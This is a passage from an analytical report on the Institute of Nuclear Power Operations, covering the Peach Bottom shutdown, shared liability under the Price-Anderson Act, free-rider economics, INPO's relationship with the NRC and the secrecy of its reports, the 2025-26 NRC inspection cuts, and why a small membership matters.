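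But the shutdown alone did not remove the executives either. They stayed for another ten months, and Austin left within days of the NRC receiving INPO's letter. The timing suggests that the letter mattered a great deal, though others were pressing the company too. That same week, the governor of Pennsylvania had petitioned the NRC for public hearings on the company's management. In its next assessment of the plant, the NRC credited the company's eventual response to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". The board most likely listened to INPO in 1988 because the company was losing money every month the plant was shut and needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

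INPO had not tried its stronger sanctions before the NRC acted. Pate first briefed the board's committee in August 1987, at the committee's request, five months after the shutdown. Nobody knows what a letter like the one of January 1988 would have achieved two years earlier.

If Rees is right that the industry changed largely through shared norms and peer pressure, Peach Bottom probably mattered most for its effect on other companies, whose executives had now seen INPO go over a chief executive's head and win. The oil spill commission took this view, describing the case as the moment the industry learned that INPO had clout. Sceptics can reply that this clout came from the NRC. One person quoted in the trade newsletter thought the industry might need a "sacrificial utility" to gain credibility, and sceptics can add that a company the government had already shut down was an easy choice. This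 is a little unfair to Pate, who had been just as blunt in January 1986. But the sceptics are right that the NRC's power moved Philadelphia Electric, and later chief executives would have known that the NRC might act if they ignored INPO.

INPO's method also kept information from the public. In 1986 people living near Peach Bottom could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their lowest grade. In September 1988, after the shutdown, Pennsylvania ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the state got access to confidential material only through a settlement the following February.

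## Shared fate: why one plant's accident costs every owner

INPO's members put up with its inspections partly because an accident at any plant could cost all of them money. William Lee, INPO's founding chairman, said of the months after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King (2008) quote the remark in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* and describe firms in this position as sharing a fate.

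An accident at one owner's plant can harm the other owners in three ways. It can turn the public against the industry, lead the government to impose new rules on every plant, or make other owners pay part of the damages. After Three Mile Island, the other owners paid nothing towards the damages, but they lost public trust and had to comply with many new rules.

### Lost trust and new rules

Outsiders cannot easily tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one. The economist Jean Tirole argued in 1996 that collective reputations arise because people who cannot see each member's conduct clearly judge it by what the group has done. Polls after Three Mile Island found that the public thought such an accident could happen again, according to Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*. Unfamiliar technology makes the problem worse. The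 psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber point out that a train wreck can kill many people without alarming the public much, because people understand trains, whereas a small mishap at a nuclear waste store may look like a sign of disasters to come.

A household that lost faith in nuclear power still had to buy electricity from its local utility, so the loss of trust hurt owners mostly through politics and regulation. Bowen, Castanias and Daley note in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983) that even newly finished reactors had to wait for their licences. A delay was expensive even for a company with an excellent record, because it had already paid for a reactor it could not use.

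Regulators have practical reasons to treat all the firms in an industry alike. A single policy is easier to administer, and officials often cannot tell the good firms from the bad. Barnett and King cite Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The government could not establish which companies had contributed to the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. The new nuclear rules were less arbitrary, because the accident had exposed a weakness in the NRC's own training requirements, and other plants that had done no more than meet those requirements probably shared it.

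### What investors thought the accidents would cost

Share prices give a rough measure of how much the other owners stood to lose. Economists estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measure how far the shares depart from that pattern after an accident. The difference estimates how much future profit investors expect the company to lose because of the accident.

Bowen and colleagues did this for 83 electric utilities over the five weeks after Three Mile Island. Aktar, who reports their results, carried out a similar study of 99 American utilities after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986.

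| Accident | Group of American utilities | Average fall relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island (five weeks) | All 83 | 4% |
| | At least 20% nuclear | 6.6% |
| | Owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors | 6.9% |
| Chernobyl (three days) | All 99 | 2.1% |
| | No nuclear plants | 0.2% (not significant) |
| | Building nuclear plants | 4.5% |
| | Already in trouble with regulators | 5.6% |

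After the Three Mile Island accident, investors treated utilities with reactors from the same manufacturer hardly any worse than other heavily nuclear companies. The two groups overlap and may have differed in other ways, but investors seem to have worried more about nuclear power in general than about one reactor design.

Aktar also used a regression to separate the factors affecting 88 utilities' shares in the first few days after Three Mile Island. Shares fell about half a percentage point more for each additional ten percentage points of nuclear capacity, about 1.4 points more if the company had a nuclear plant under construction, and about 2.6 points more if it was already in trouble with the NRC. This is roughly what one would expect if investors feared tougher regulation, since unfinished plants still needed licences and companies in trouble had the least goodwill to draw on. Companies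 with more people living near their plants also lost more, but that result is statistically weak.

Two other studies broadly agree. Hill and Schneeweis (1983), using monthly data, found significant losses at 34 nuclear utilities and none at 30 others, as Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) report in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy stocks*. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986) found that lenders demanded a higher return on all electric utilities' bonds after the accident, with the largest increase for companies that had reactors.

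Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, disagree. They followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks on either side of the accident and found a negligible effect on both groups. Only General Public Utilities (GPU), Metropolitan Edison's parent company, lost heavily. Even its loss stopped being statistically significant once they allowed for changes in risk, although GPU had cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. A test this weak could easily have missed a real effect on other utilities. Given how much utility shares swung from week to week after the accident, the nuclear group's returns could have drifted by about 15 percentage points over 60 weeks by chance alone, which would hide a fall of 6 or 7 per cent. The study still leaves open whether the losses lasted.

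Chernobyl helps to separate the channels, because American owners had no liability for damage in the Soviet Union and their reactors had a very different design. Even so, Aktar estimates that the accident reduced the value of American utilities by more than $7 billion in three days. Part of the loss may reflect fear that Congress would raise the industry's liability at home, which it did a few years later, but most of it was probably due to fear of public opposition and stricter regulation. In an ABC News survey, 58 per cent of respondents said Chernobyl had made them more fearful of a similar accident in the United States.

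Foreign accidents do not always have this effect. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Ferstl and colleagues found abnormal losses at nuclear companies in Japan, France and Germany but could not confirm any in the United States. The German government announced within three days that it would reconsider its nuclear policy. American owners had much less reason to expect a policy change, and few of them were building reactors. How much an accident at one plant hurts other owners therefore depends a good deal on what they expect the government to do afterward.

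### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much reactor owners can owe the public after a nuclear accident and makes them insure one another up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) explain how it works.

Each owner first buys as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. The annual premium averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025. If an accident causes less than $500 million of damage to the public, this insurance covers it and the other owners pay nothing.

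Above $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the cost of an accident equally. They pay through retrospective premiums, which are charged only after an accident and capped at about $158 million per reactor. The pool contains 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates, so it can raise about $15.0 billion. Private insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion.

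If that is not enough, owners can face a 5 per cent surcharge, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so the full amount would take nearly seven years to collect. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

The owners' liability ends at $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide more. An accident could exceed that limit. Damages to the public from Fukushima have passed $90 billion, according to press reports. Three reactors released radioactive material there, and a similar accident in the United States would count as three incidents, with a combined limit of $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims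 can count on being paid, which they could not if they had to sue a bankrupt utility.

Owners pay the same charge for every large reactor, however well they run it. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, private insurance would cover $500 million. Owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the damaged one.

### Did shared liability produce INPO?

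Some writers trace INPO to this arrangement. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls Price-Anderson a "suicide pact" and argues that owners realised only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another, and founded INPO in response. Reddy, in an essay on insurance, claims only that INPO emerged partly because operators saw that they might have to pay for others' negligence.

The main difficulty is timing, because owners had shared liability for several years without setting up anything like INPO. The Act was 22 years old in 1979, and Congress had added the retrospective premiums in 1975. Devanney answers that the owners had not noticed, which is possible, since people often ignore a remote liability until an accident happens.

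But the amounts were also small. Aktar puts the limit on liability in the early 1980s at $660 million, of which private insurance covered $160 million. The remaining $500 million comes to about $5 million for each of roughly 100 reactors, about what Philadelphia Electric later spent on replacement electricity in one month of the Peach Bottom shutdown. No accident has ever triggered the charge, not even Three Mile Island. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, well within the $140 million of private cover then available.

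The founders also gave other reasons, chiefly the threat to the industry's survival. The insurance Selby mentioned was the new mutual scheme that became NEIL. At Lee's 1980 briefing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman introduced INPO as a major result of the accident and the reviews that followed. Shared liability therefore probably played a small part in INPO's founding. It may do more to hold INPO together now, because the maximum charge per reactor has risen about 30-fold, or roughly sevenfold after inflation.

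### The reputation commons and a test in chemicals

King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) argued that an industry's reputation can work like a commons, a resource that many people use and nobody controls. In an open fishery, for example, each crew keeps all of its extra catch but bears only a fraction of the damage to the stock, so together the crews take too many fish. Similarly, a firm that skimps on safety keeps the savings, while every firm shares the damage to the industry's reputation.

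Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry, which has frequent accidents. Its own crisis came in December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, whose first rules came out in late 1989. Barnett and King searched newspapers for chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found 92 that met their criteria, excluding Bhopal. From a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations, they measured how the share prices of the other companies moved in the five days after each accident.

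Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent in the five years after Bhopal, then became negligible once Responsible Care began. The crisis evidently made each company more vulnerable to the others' mistakes. The companies that had the accidents themselves lost about 1.0 per cent on average over the whole period.

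It is less certain that Responsible Care reduced the losses. Something else might have changed after 1989, although Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal were fading and found no sign of it. They also found that accidents at member companies became less damaging to the rest of the industry, which suggests the programme helped. But earlier studies had found that members did not reduce pollution faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked mainly through communication, as members opened their plants to visitors and explained the risks to local officials.

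This result suggests that a shared reputation may not make firms safer, because an industry may be able to protect its reputation without improving its conduct. INPO was less able to do this because it keeps its findings about individual plants secret and so cannot use them to reassure the public.

Companies outside Responsible Care gained as much from it as members did. Barnett and King could not explain why companies joined when they could have had the same protection for free.

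The worst firms may also matter more than the average. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014) studies European chlorine producers, who acted together to restore their reputation after critics called them unsafe. If one bad plant can undo the work of all the others, INPO is right to watch its weakest members most closely.

### Why a shared fate does not stop free riding

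A simple calculation shows why firms that share a fate would want to inspect one another, and why each would still be tempted to cut corners. Suppose an industry has n firms. One of them can save c a year by spending less on maintenance and training, which raises its chance of a serious accident that year by p. An accident would cost that firm L and each of the other n − 1 firms S.

The firm's expected loss rises by pL. If it considers only its own money, it will cut care whenever c is greater than pL. The other firms' expected losses rise by a total of p(n − 1)S, but the firm's accounts don't include these losses. The industry loses from the cut whenever c is less than pL + p(n − 1)S. So when c is between pL and pL + p(n − 1)S, the firm gains by cutting care but the industry loses.

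Suppose one firm in an industry of 25 can save $10 million (c) by cutting care, which raises its chance of an accident by half a percentage point (p), or one extra accident every 200 years. An accident would cost that firm $1 billion (L), close to the $975 million that Chen and colleagues give as the estimated cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island, and would cost every other firm $200 million (S). Cutting care adds $5 million to the firm's own expected losses, so it comes out $5 million ahead. Expected losses rise by $1 million at each of the other 24 firms, or $24 million in total, so the industry as a whole is $19 million worse off.

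The others would therefore gain by paying up to qp(n − 1)S for an inspection that has a probability q of making the firm restore its standards. With an even chance of success, that is $12 million in total but only $500,000 for each of them, which would pay for a limited inspection at best. They have to pool their money, as INPO's members do through their dues.

If all 25 firms give in to the same temptation, each saves $10 million but expects to lose $29 million, $5 million from its own accidents and $24 million from everyone else's. Every firm would be better off if they all took care. Yet each can gain $5 million by cutting care, whatever the others do, because its own conduct doesn't affect its losses from the others' accidents. With a larger S, every firm would worry more about the other 24, but c would still exceed pL.

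The same problem affects the inspections. If dues are $3 million a year, a firm that leaves the scheme and takes less care gains $8 million, as long as the others keep the scheme going. A shared fate can explain why the utilities wanted a body like INPO, but not why each of them stays in it and does what it asks.

For that, the firm has to face a penalty, F, when inspectors find that it has cut care. The firm will take care if qF is greater than c − pL, so in this example, with an even chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. For a nuclear utility, the penalty could be embarrassment in front of other chief executives, higher insurance premiums from NEIL or trouble with the NRC, rather than a fine.

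A firm that could not pay for its own accident would need a larger penalty, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof", and Trout lists this among the main reasons firms take too little care. If the firm in the example were worth only $600 million, its expected loss from cutting care would fall from $5 million to $3 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $14 million.

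The Price-Anderson Act divides large claims equally among reactors, which shifts much of the cost of an accident from the plant's owner to the other owners. This gives owners more reason to watch one another and less reason to be careful themselves, although a small utility could never have paid a $9.5 billion claim on its own.

The calculation assumes that firms know their risks, but they probably did not before Three Mile Island, when the industry equated safety with compliance. If the true value of p in the example were two percentage points instead of half a point, cutting care would cost the firm $20 million a year in expected losses and save it only $10 million. The firm would therefore have a selfish reason to listen to an inspector who pointed this out. Some of INPO's early work probably consisted of showing firms risks they had underestimated, which would have made free riding less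 of a problem than the calculation suggests.

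## Backing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

INPO has always worked alongside the NRC. The NRC enforces the legal minimum under the Atomic Energy Act, and INPO pushes plants to exceed it. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every operating reactor site. Both bodies consider the licence holder solely responsible for running its plant safely.

In practice, the NRC and INPO look at many of the same things, including maintenance, training and safety culture. If a plant meets the regulations but is mediocre, the NRC has little to enforce, so it is left to INPO to press the plant's managers to improve. The government has recognised INPO's contribution by giving it tax status as a charity that "relieves the burden of Government".

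### The agreement between the NRC and INPO

The NRC and INPO set out their relations in a memorandum of agreement. Dircks (1981), in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, told the NRC's commissioners that an early version covered the sharing of operating data. The current version dates from December 2022. An earlier one, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), shows in detail how the arrangement works.

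The 2007 agreement between the NRC and INPO was not legally binding. The NRC could depart from it whenever it thought its duties required, and promised only to warn INPO first if practical. Under the agreement, the NRC could not use its meetings with INPO to get INPO's advice on policy, and had to publish the minutes. INPO had wanted from the start to avoid becoming, or appearing to become, an arm of the government or an adviser to it.

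INPO gave the NRC more information than it received. It supplied its finished incident reports, access to its database of equipment failures and some performance figures, while the NRC generally could not share anything it was withholding from the public. The NRC still uses operating data that INPO collects, which saves plants from reporting the same figures twice. Staff from both bodies also held regular calls about recent incidents. GAO found in 1991 that the NRC sometimes held back a warning because INPO had already issued one. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC could take INPO's report into account but could not withhold a warning solely because of it.

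INPO expected its members to let NRC inspectors read their evaluation reports at the plant, and NRC managers could read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. NRC staff could also watch a few evaluations each year if the plant's owner agreed. The NRC could therefore learn what INPO had found without keeping copies that the public might have requested under freedom of information law.

The hardest question was what the NRC should do with INPO's findings. Plant staff would stop talking to INPO if the NRC punished every fault it found, but INPO would be protecting companies that broke the law if it kept violations to itself. The NRC therefore agreed to pursue INPO's findings only when they involved a significant safety problem and it had no reasonable alternative. If an INPO evaluation led a utility to discover a violation, the NRC would credit the utility with finding it, which usually means more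 lenient treatment. INPO tells a plant's managers about anything they have to report to the NRC. If they do not report a violation, INPO must make sure that the NRC hears about it, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's national report.

### How INPO came to accredit training

The NRC relies on INPO most heavily for training, which the Kemeny Commission had sharply criticised. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant staff, through regulations or "other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance". INPO was already building its accreditation programme, and in 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement that endorsed the programme and postponed any new training rules for at least two years.

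The National Academy for Nuclear Training, which INPO runs, brings together the utilities' training efforts. To get a programme accredited, a utility first evaluates it with help from INPO's staff. A team from INPO and other utilities then visits the plant and writes a report. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes the final decision. It can award, renew or withdraw accreditation, defer a decision, or put a programme on probation. The NRC nominates some of the board's members, who have full votes but cannot be NRC employees. NRC staff may watch the board's meetings but must leave before it deliberates.

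The board is more independent than the rest of INPO because most members of each panel come from outside the nuclear utilities. It can also formally withdraw its approval, a sanction that INPO's plant evaluations lack.

The watchdog group Public Citizen sued the NRC, arguing that it had not done what Congress asked. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements, in whatever form, and that a policy statement did not impose any. A utility that neglected its training might therefore have lost INPO's approval, but it would not have violated the policy statement.

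In 1993 the NRC issued a binding rule that requires plants to train nine categories of workers, including shift supervisors, electricians and chemistry technicians, through a "systems approach to training". For electricians, for example, the plant has to analyse the job, write down what they must be able to do, design the teaching around those objectives and test whether they have met them. It then has to check how they perform at work and revise the training if necessary.

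INPO's accredited programmes already used this approach, so the rule probably changed little in most classrooms. It had more effect on what could happen when a programme failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts accredited programmes as consistent with its rules, but a plant may instead comply without accreditation and have the NRC inspect its training. If the board puts a programme on probation, the NRC checks that the plant is still safe and legal. It does not assume the plant has broken the rule, because the board's standard is higher than the legal minimum. If the board withdraws accreditation, the plant has to explain the circumstances to the NRC. The NRC inspects immediately if the cause is a breakdown in the training process or a significant safety issue, and can follow up with a formal order.

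Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak," to INPO over training. The NRC has handed over most of the routine checking of courses, but it still decides who may operate a reactor. Since 1999 it has let utilities draft the licensing examinations, and most of them do, but it reviews the drafts and conducts all the practical tests itself. It also avoids citing INPO's training documents as a way to satisfy its rules, so that they do not turn into regulations. This reliance on INPO is fairly cautious, because bad training should eventually show up in operators' examination results. Mechanics and electricians do not take these examinations, so for them the NRC depends more on INPO and on its own inspections.

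### Does INPO need the NRC's threat?

Joseph Rees credited INPO's success largely to professional norms and peer pressure, but he thought these needed the NRC behind them. He compared the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, because INPO's members knew it might step in if they ignored INPO. Rees and Neil Gunningham, a scholar of regulation, developed the point in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), arguing that self-regulation seldom works well alone and does better when a government agency stands ready to act. A company that resists its peers then has to consider what the agency will do, and companies that comply have some assurance that laggards will not get away with it.

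Peach Bottom supports this view, since the company's leadership changed only after the NRC had shut the plant. The history of training also offers some support. When the NRC postponed its own training rules in 1985, utilities had a good reason to get their programmes accredited, because failure would have invited the regulations they wanted to avoid. But they had already committed to accreditation by then, so the threat may only have kept them on schedule.

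Even INPO's strongest formal sanction, suspending a member, depends partly on the NRC. INPO's written policy allows suspension if a member remains unresponsive after INPO has gone to the member's chief executive and board. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would seriously affect a utility's operations, partly by limiting its ability to get the insurance the NRC requires.

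The NRC's power does not fully explain INPO's success. The agency could already fine and close plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, yet the industry failed to share warnings that might have prevented it. The NRC also cannot directly punish a plant for falling short of a standard that only INPO sets. When a utility replaces fuel that leaks within the legal limits, it is probably thinking about its INPO grade, its reputation or the cost of a later shutdown. The threat of NRC penalties may still help indirectly, because a plant that operates well above the legal minimum is less likely to fall below it.

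No American power reactor has operated under INPO without the NRC, so nobody can measure how much the threat of NRC action contributes to INPO's results. INPO probably needs the NRC mainly for the few companies that do not respond to pressure from their peers. For the rest, INPO's inspections and advice probably account for much of its effect.

### *Critical Mass* and the secrecy of INPO's reports

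In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of Public Citizen, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on safety incidents. INPO had given them to the NRC voluntarily, on the understanding that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused, and the case went through the courts for years.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold commercial information that is "confidential". Under a test from 1974, information was confidential if disclosing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies have to provide. It adopted an easier test for information they volunteer, which an agency could withhold if the supplier would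 not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the court let the NRC withhold them.

The majority reasoned that the government has a different interest in information it requires than in information companies volunteer. A company that has to file a report will keep filing it after the report becomes public, though perhaps less frankly, but a company that volunteers one may stop. Critical Mass argued that the NRC could have ordered the industry to hand over the reports, and that agencies and companies might now agree to keep reporting voluntary so that the reports stay secret. The court answered that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public.

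Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. She thought the new test removed an independent judicial check, because what the public could see would depend largely on a company's own habits. In 2019 the Supreme Court went further than the majority had, rejecting the requirement to show competitive harm altogether in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

INPO defends secrecy by warning that misuse of its reports by outsiders would make it harder to get information and to criticise plants honestly. This is plausible, because a maintenance supervisor who expects a remark to turn up in a newspaper or in court will be more careful about making it. The inspectors would probably write more carefully too, and a report that hedges every criticism is less useful to the plant.

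The argument is weaker for serious incidents than for conversations. Plants have to send the NRC detailed reports of significant events within 60 days, and they keep filing them even though the NRC publishes nearly all of them. But filing is compulsory, and the reports leave out many of the minor faults and near misses that INPO wants to hear about.

The case against secrecy is that people who live near a plant bear some of the risk but cannot see what the industry knows about it. A coalition that wanted to close the Nine Mile Point 1 reactor in New York complained to Senator D'Amato, in a letter kept in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, that the NRC had transferred some of its monitoring to INPO, which did not have to share its findings with the agency and prohibited their release to the public. The NRC could see somewhat more than the letter suggests, at least under the later agreement.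 But the coalition was right about the public, which loses a way to check the NRC as well as INPO. If INPO gives a plant a low grade and the NRC does nothing, outsiders don't know to ask why.

Under the 2007 agreement, if either body based an important safety conclusion on restricted information, it was supposed to take steps to lift the restriction once it had verified the information. This safeguard protects the public only when one of them decides to act. Publishing INPO's grades after about ten years would give outsiders a better check. It would probably reduce candour only slightly, since most of the managers concerned would have moved on, and it would help settle whether the grades have become more generous.

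### The NRC's reforms since May 2025

President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC on 23 May 2025. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* called the agency's structure and staffing "misaligned" with Congress's instruction not to unduly restrict the benefits of nuclear power. It told the NRC to reorganise and reduce its staff, although the teams that license new reactors could grow. It also told the agency to revise its oversight of operating plants to reduce "unnecessary burdens". Some of this work had begun under the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law that asked the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections.

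On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to plant inspections since the present system began in 2000. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 per cent, including changes from 2025 and cuts then proposed for security inspections. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) applies the 38 per cent to safety inspections alone and gives a figure of 50 per cent for security inspections. The commissioners approved the security changes on 3 April, and the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) also says these changes will halve the resources used.

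The resident inspectors will stay, but specialist teams will visit less often. NRC staff had proposed combining the engineering inspections into one a year, which would have cut them from 280 hours a year to 175. The chairman, Ho Nieh, urged the commissioners to hold the combined inspection only once every three years, and they agreed. If each one takes 175 hours, that is about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 per cent. The commissioners were more cautious about the inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which had produced more findings than any other inspection. Staff wanted to fold the separate team visit into other inspections. The commissioners kept it, but with two inspectors instead of four, and every three years instead of every two.

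The NRC has also changed how it responds to inspection findings, which it grades by colour. "White" means low to moderate significance. A plant already under extra scrutiny because of a white finding will no longer move up to the next level merely because it receives more of them. This weakens the threat that repeated lapses will lead to tougher treatment. White findings that a plant identifies itself will not count towards its rating, which may encourage honesty, much as the agreement with INPO does.

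The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026). The president's order came ten months into that period, so it cannot account for all of the losses. In February 2026, the agency started what it called a "major reorganization," according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reorganizing Following Trump Order* (Natter, 2026).

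There is a reasonable case for fewer inspections, since plants perform much better than they did in 2000 and the NRC found that several kinds of inspection took a lot of time and found very little. But inspections that find little can still keep standards high, because managers know they are coming. One NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed. The effects will take time to appear, since Morgan Lewis expects most of the changes to start only with the next inspection cycle.

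Nieh has defended the cuts partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The commissioners have not assigned INPO any of the inspections they are dropping, and they have not proposed in their decisions that it take over the NRC's work. INPO wrote in January 2025, before the president's order, that it does not supplant the regulator. It would be poorly suited to replacing the NRC because it promises its members confidentiality and has no power to compel them.

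Even so, the NRC now informally relies more on INPO, which is risky if INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC. INPO has also reduced its visits to strong plants, and both bodies use much of the same performance data, so both might miss a decline that the data did not show.

The cuts could also make INPO less attractive to new companies. Accreditation spares a plant some NRC inspections of its training, one practical reward for taking part. That reward shrinks as the NRC does fewer inspections anyway. The NRC is still working out how to oversee advanced reactors, and Morgan Lewis notes that some may not have resident inspectors.

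## Few members, alike and not competing

New companies are an unfamiliar problem for INPO. For more than forty years, nearly all its new members had bought existing plants, and its membership shrank.

### Who belongs, and why the group stayed closed

INPO had 27 members in 2007 and 22 in 2025, mainly because companies merged or sold their reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that the three largest companies had come to control a third of American nuclear capacity, whereas until the late 1990s most companies owned only one or two reactors. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, that implies roughly 50 owners, so INPO probably began with about twice as many members as it has now. TerraPower's admission in July 2026 should have brought the total to 23.

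The members differ in ownership. The World Association of Nuclear Operators' *Atlanta Centre* page lists investor-owned companies such as Duke and Constellation alongside the federal Tennessee Valley Authority and the Nebraska Public Power District.

Outsiders could not easily undercut INPO's members. A company needs a licence to run a commercial reactor, and for decades hardly any newcomers applied for one. When a utility sold a reactor, the buyer took over the licence and joined INPO. Owners also could not avoid INPO's standards by moving. A chemical company that dislikes its industry's rules can build its next factory abroad, but a nuclear plant stays where it is and sells to the local grid.

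### Why numbers matter

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group provides something that all its members enjoy, each member weighs its contribution against its share of the benefit, which usually shrinks as the group grows. Members of a small group also notice who has not contributed. In a large group, one missing contribution makes no visible difference, so nobody reacts. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive.

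INPO is small by this standard, but it also offers private rewards. *New Nuclear*, its page for new companies, promises members performance data from the whole industry, staff on loan and management courses.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in 1988 that a larger group can also have an advantage, because it can more easily pay for a shared good that costs about the same however many people use it. INPO's incident database is roughly this kind of good. Mergers have not made it harder to fund, because dues depend on the number of sites and reactors, which mergers do not change.

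Companies that expect to deal with one another for decades have a further reason to behave, which economists analyse as a repeated game. Suppose a firm gains g a year by falling below the group's standard. The others find out after T years and then punish it, which costs it H in every later year. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received a year from now. The firm's gains are worth g(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) today, and its later losses are worth Hδᵀ/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps to the standard if

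Hδᵀ > g(1 − δᵀ).

The firm in the earlier example on shared fate gained $5 million a year by cutting care, even after allowing for its own higher risk of an accident. Suppose punishment also costs it $5 million a year, through higher insurance premiums and closer attention from the NRC, and that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Suppose also that each firm has one plant, and that this firm starts cutting care just after an inspection, so the next one is as far off as possible.

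| Members | Inspections a year | Delay before discovery | Value today of the gains | Value today of the losses | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 year | $5.0 million | $45.0 million | No |
| 25 | 5 | 5 years | $20.5 million | $29.5 million | No |
| 50 | 5 | 10 years | $32.6 million | $17.4 million | Yes |
| 50 | 25 | 2 years | $9.5 million | $40.5 million | No |

Cheating becomes worthwhile once the delay exceeds about six and a half years. In this example, the number of members matters only because the same inspectors take longer to inspect a larger group. The last row shows that hiring more inspectors solves the problem. INPO did roughly this. In 1986, when it probably had far more members than today, it evaluated plants about every 15 months.

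Members are also more likely to carry out the punishment when there are few of them. Confronting a fellow chief executive is unpleasant, and in a group of several hundred, each would be tempted to leave it to somebody else. A chief executive who stays silent is more noticeable in a group of about 25 that meets every year. INPO's staff also do much of the confronting for them.

A group can become too concentrated, though. The companies with the largest fleets pay much of INPO's budget, and INPO may find them harder to confront than a utility with one plant. But these companies also have the most to lose from an accident elsewhere, which should make them want INPO to be strict.

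The calculation assumes that the firm will still be in business when the punishment comes. A company about to close its plant, or one that may run out of money next year, has much less reason to care what the other members will do to it in five years.

### Similar machines

Peer inspection works only if the inspectors understand what they see. Every reactor in today's American commercial fleet is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel. There are two main types, and plants of the same type can differ considerably because several manufacturers and many engineering firms designed them. But an experienced operator from one plant can usually follow what a crew at another is doing and tell a real technical constraint from an excuse.

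Similar machines also break in similar ways. A report about a faulty valve is more useful to a plant that has the same valve, so members get useful reports in return for the ones they file.

### Local monopolies had little to lose by sharing

In 1979 most American utilities were regulated monopolies. Each had the exclusive right to supply electricity in its own area, at rates that regulators set to cover its costs and give it a return on its investments. Consumers Power in Michigan would not have lost any customers by teaching a utility in Arizona everything it knew about running a reactor.

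Davis and Wolfram explain that the same system gave utilities little financial reason to run their reactors well. If a reactor stood idle, the utility burned more coal or gas, and regulators usually let it pass on the extra cost. Some states tried to correct this in the 1980s by tying payments to performance. From 1988, for instance, Pacific Gas and Electric in California received a fixed rate for every kilowatt-hour its Diablo Canyon plant produced.

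INPO developed among companies that could share their knowledge while losing almost nothing, but had weak commercial reasons to use what they learned from each other. That changed when many states opened their electricity markets to competition.

### What happened when owners began to compete

Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sold the power in competitive wholesale markets. An owner could now gain from a competitor's trouble, because when a large reactor shuts down on a hot afternoon, the price of electricity tends to rise and other generators in the region earn more.

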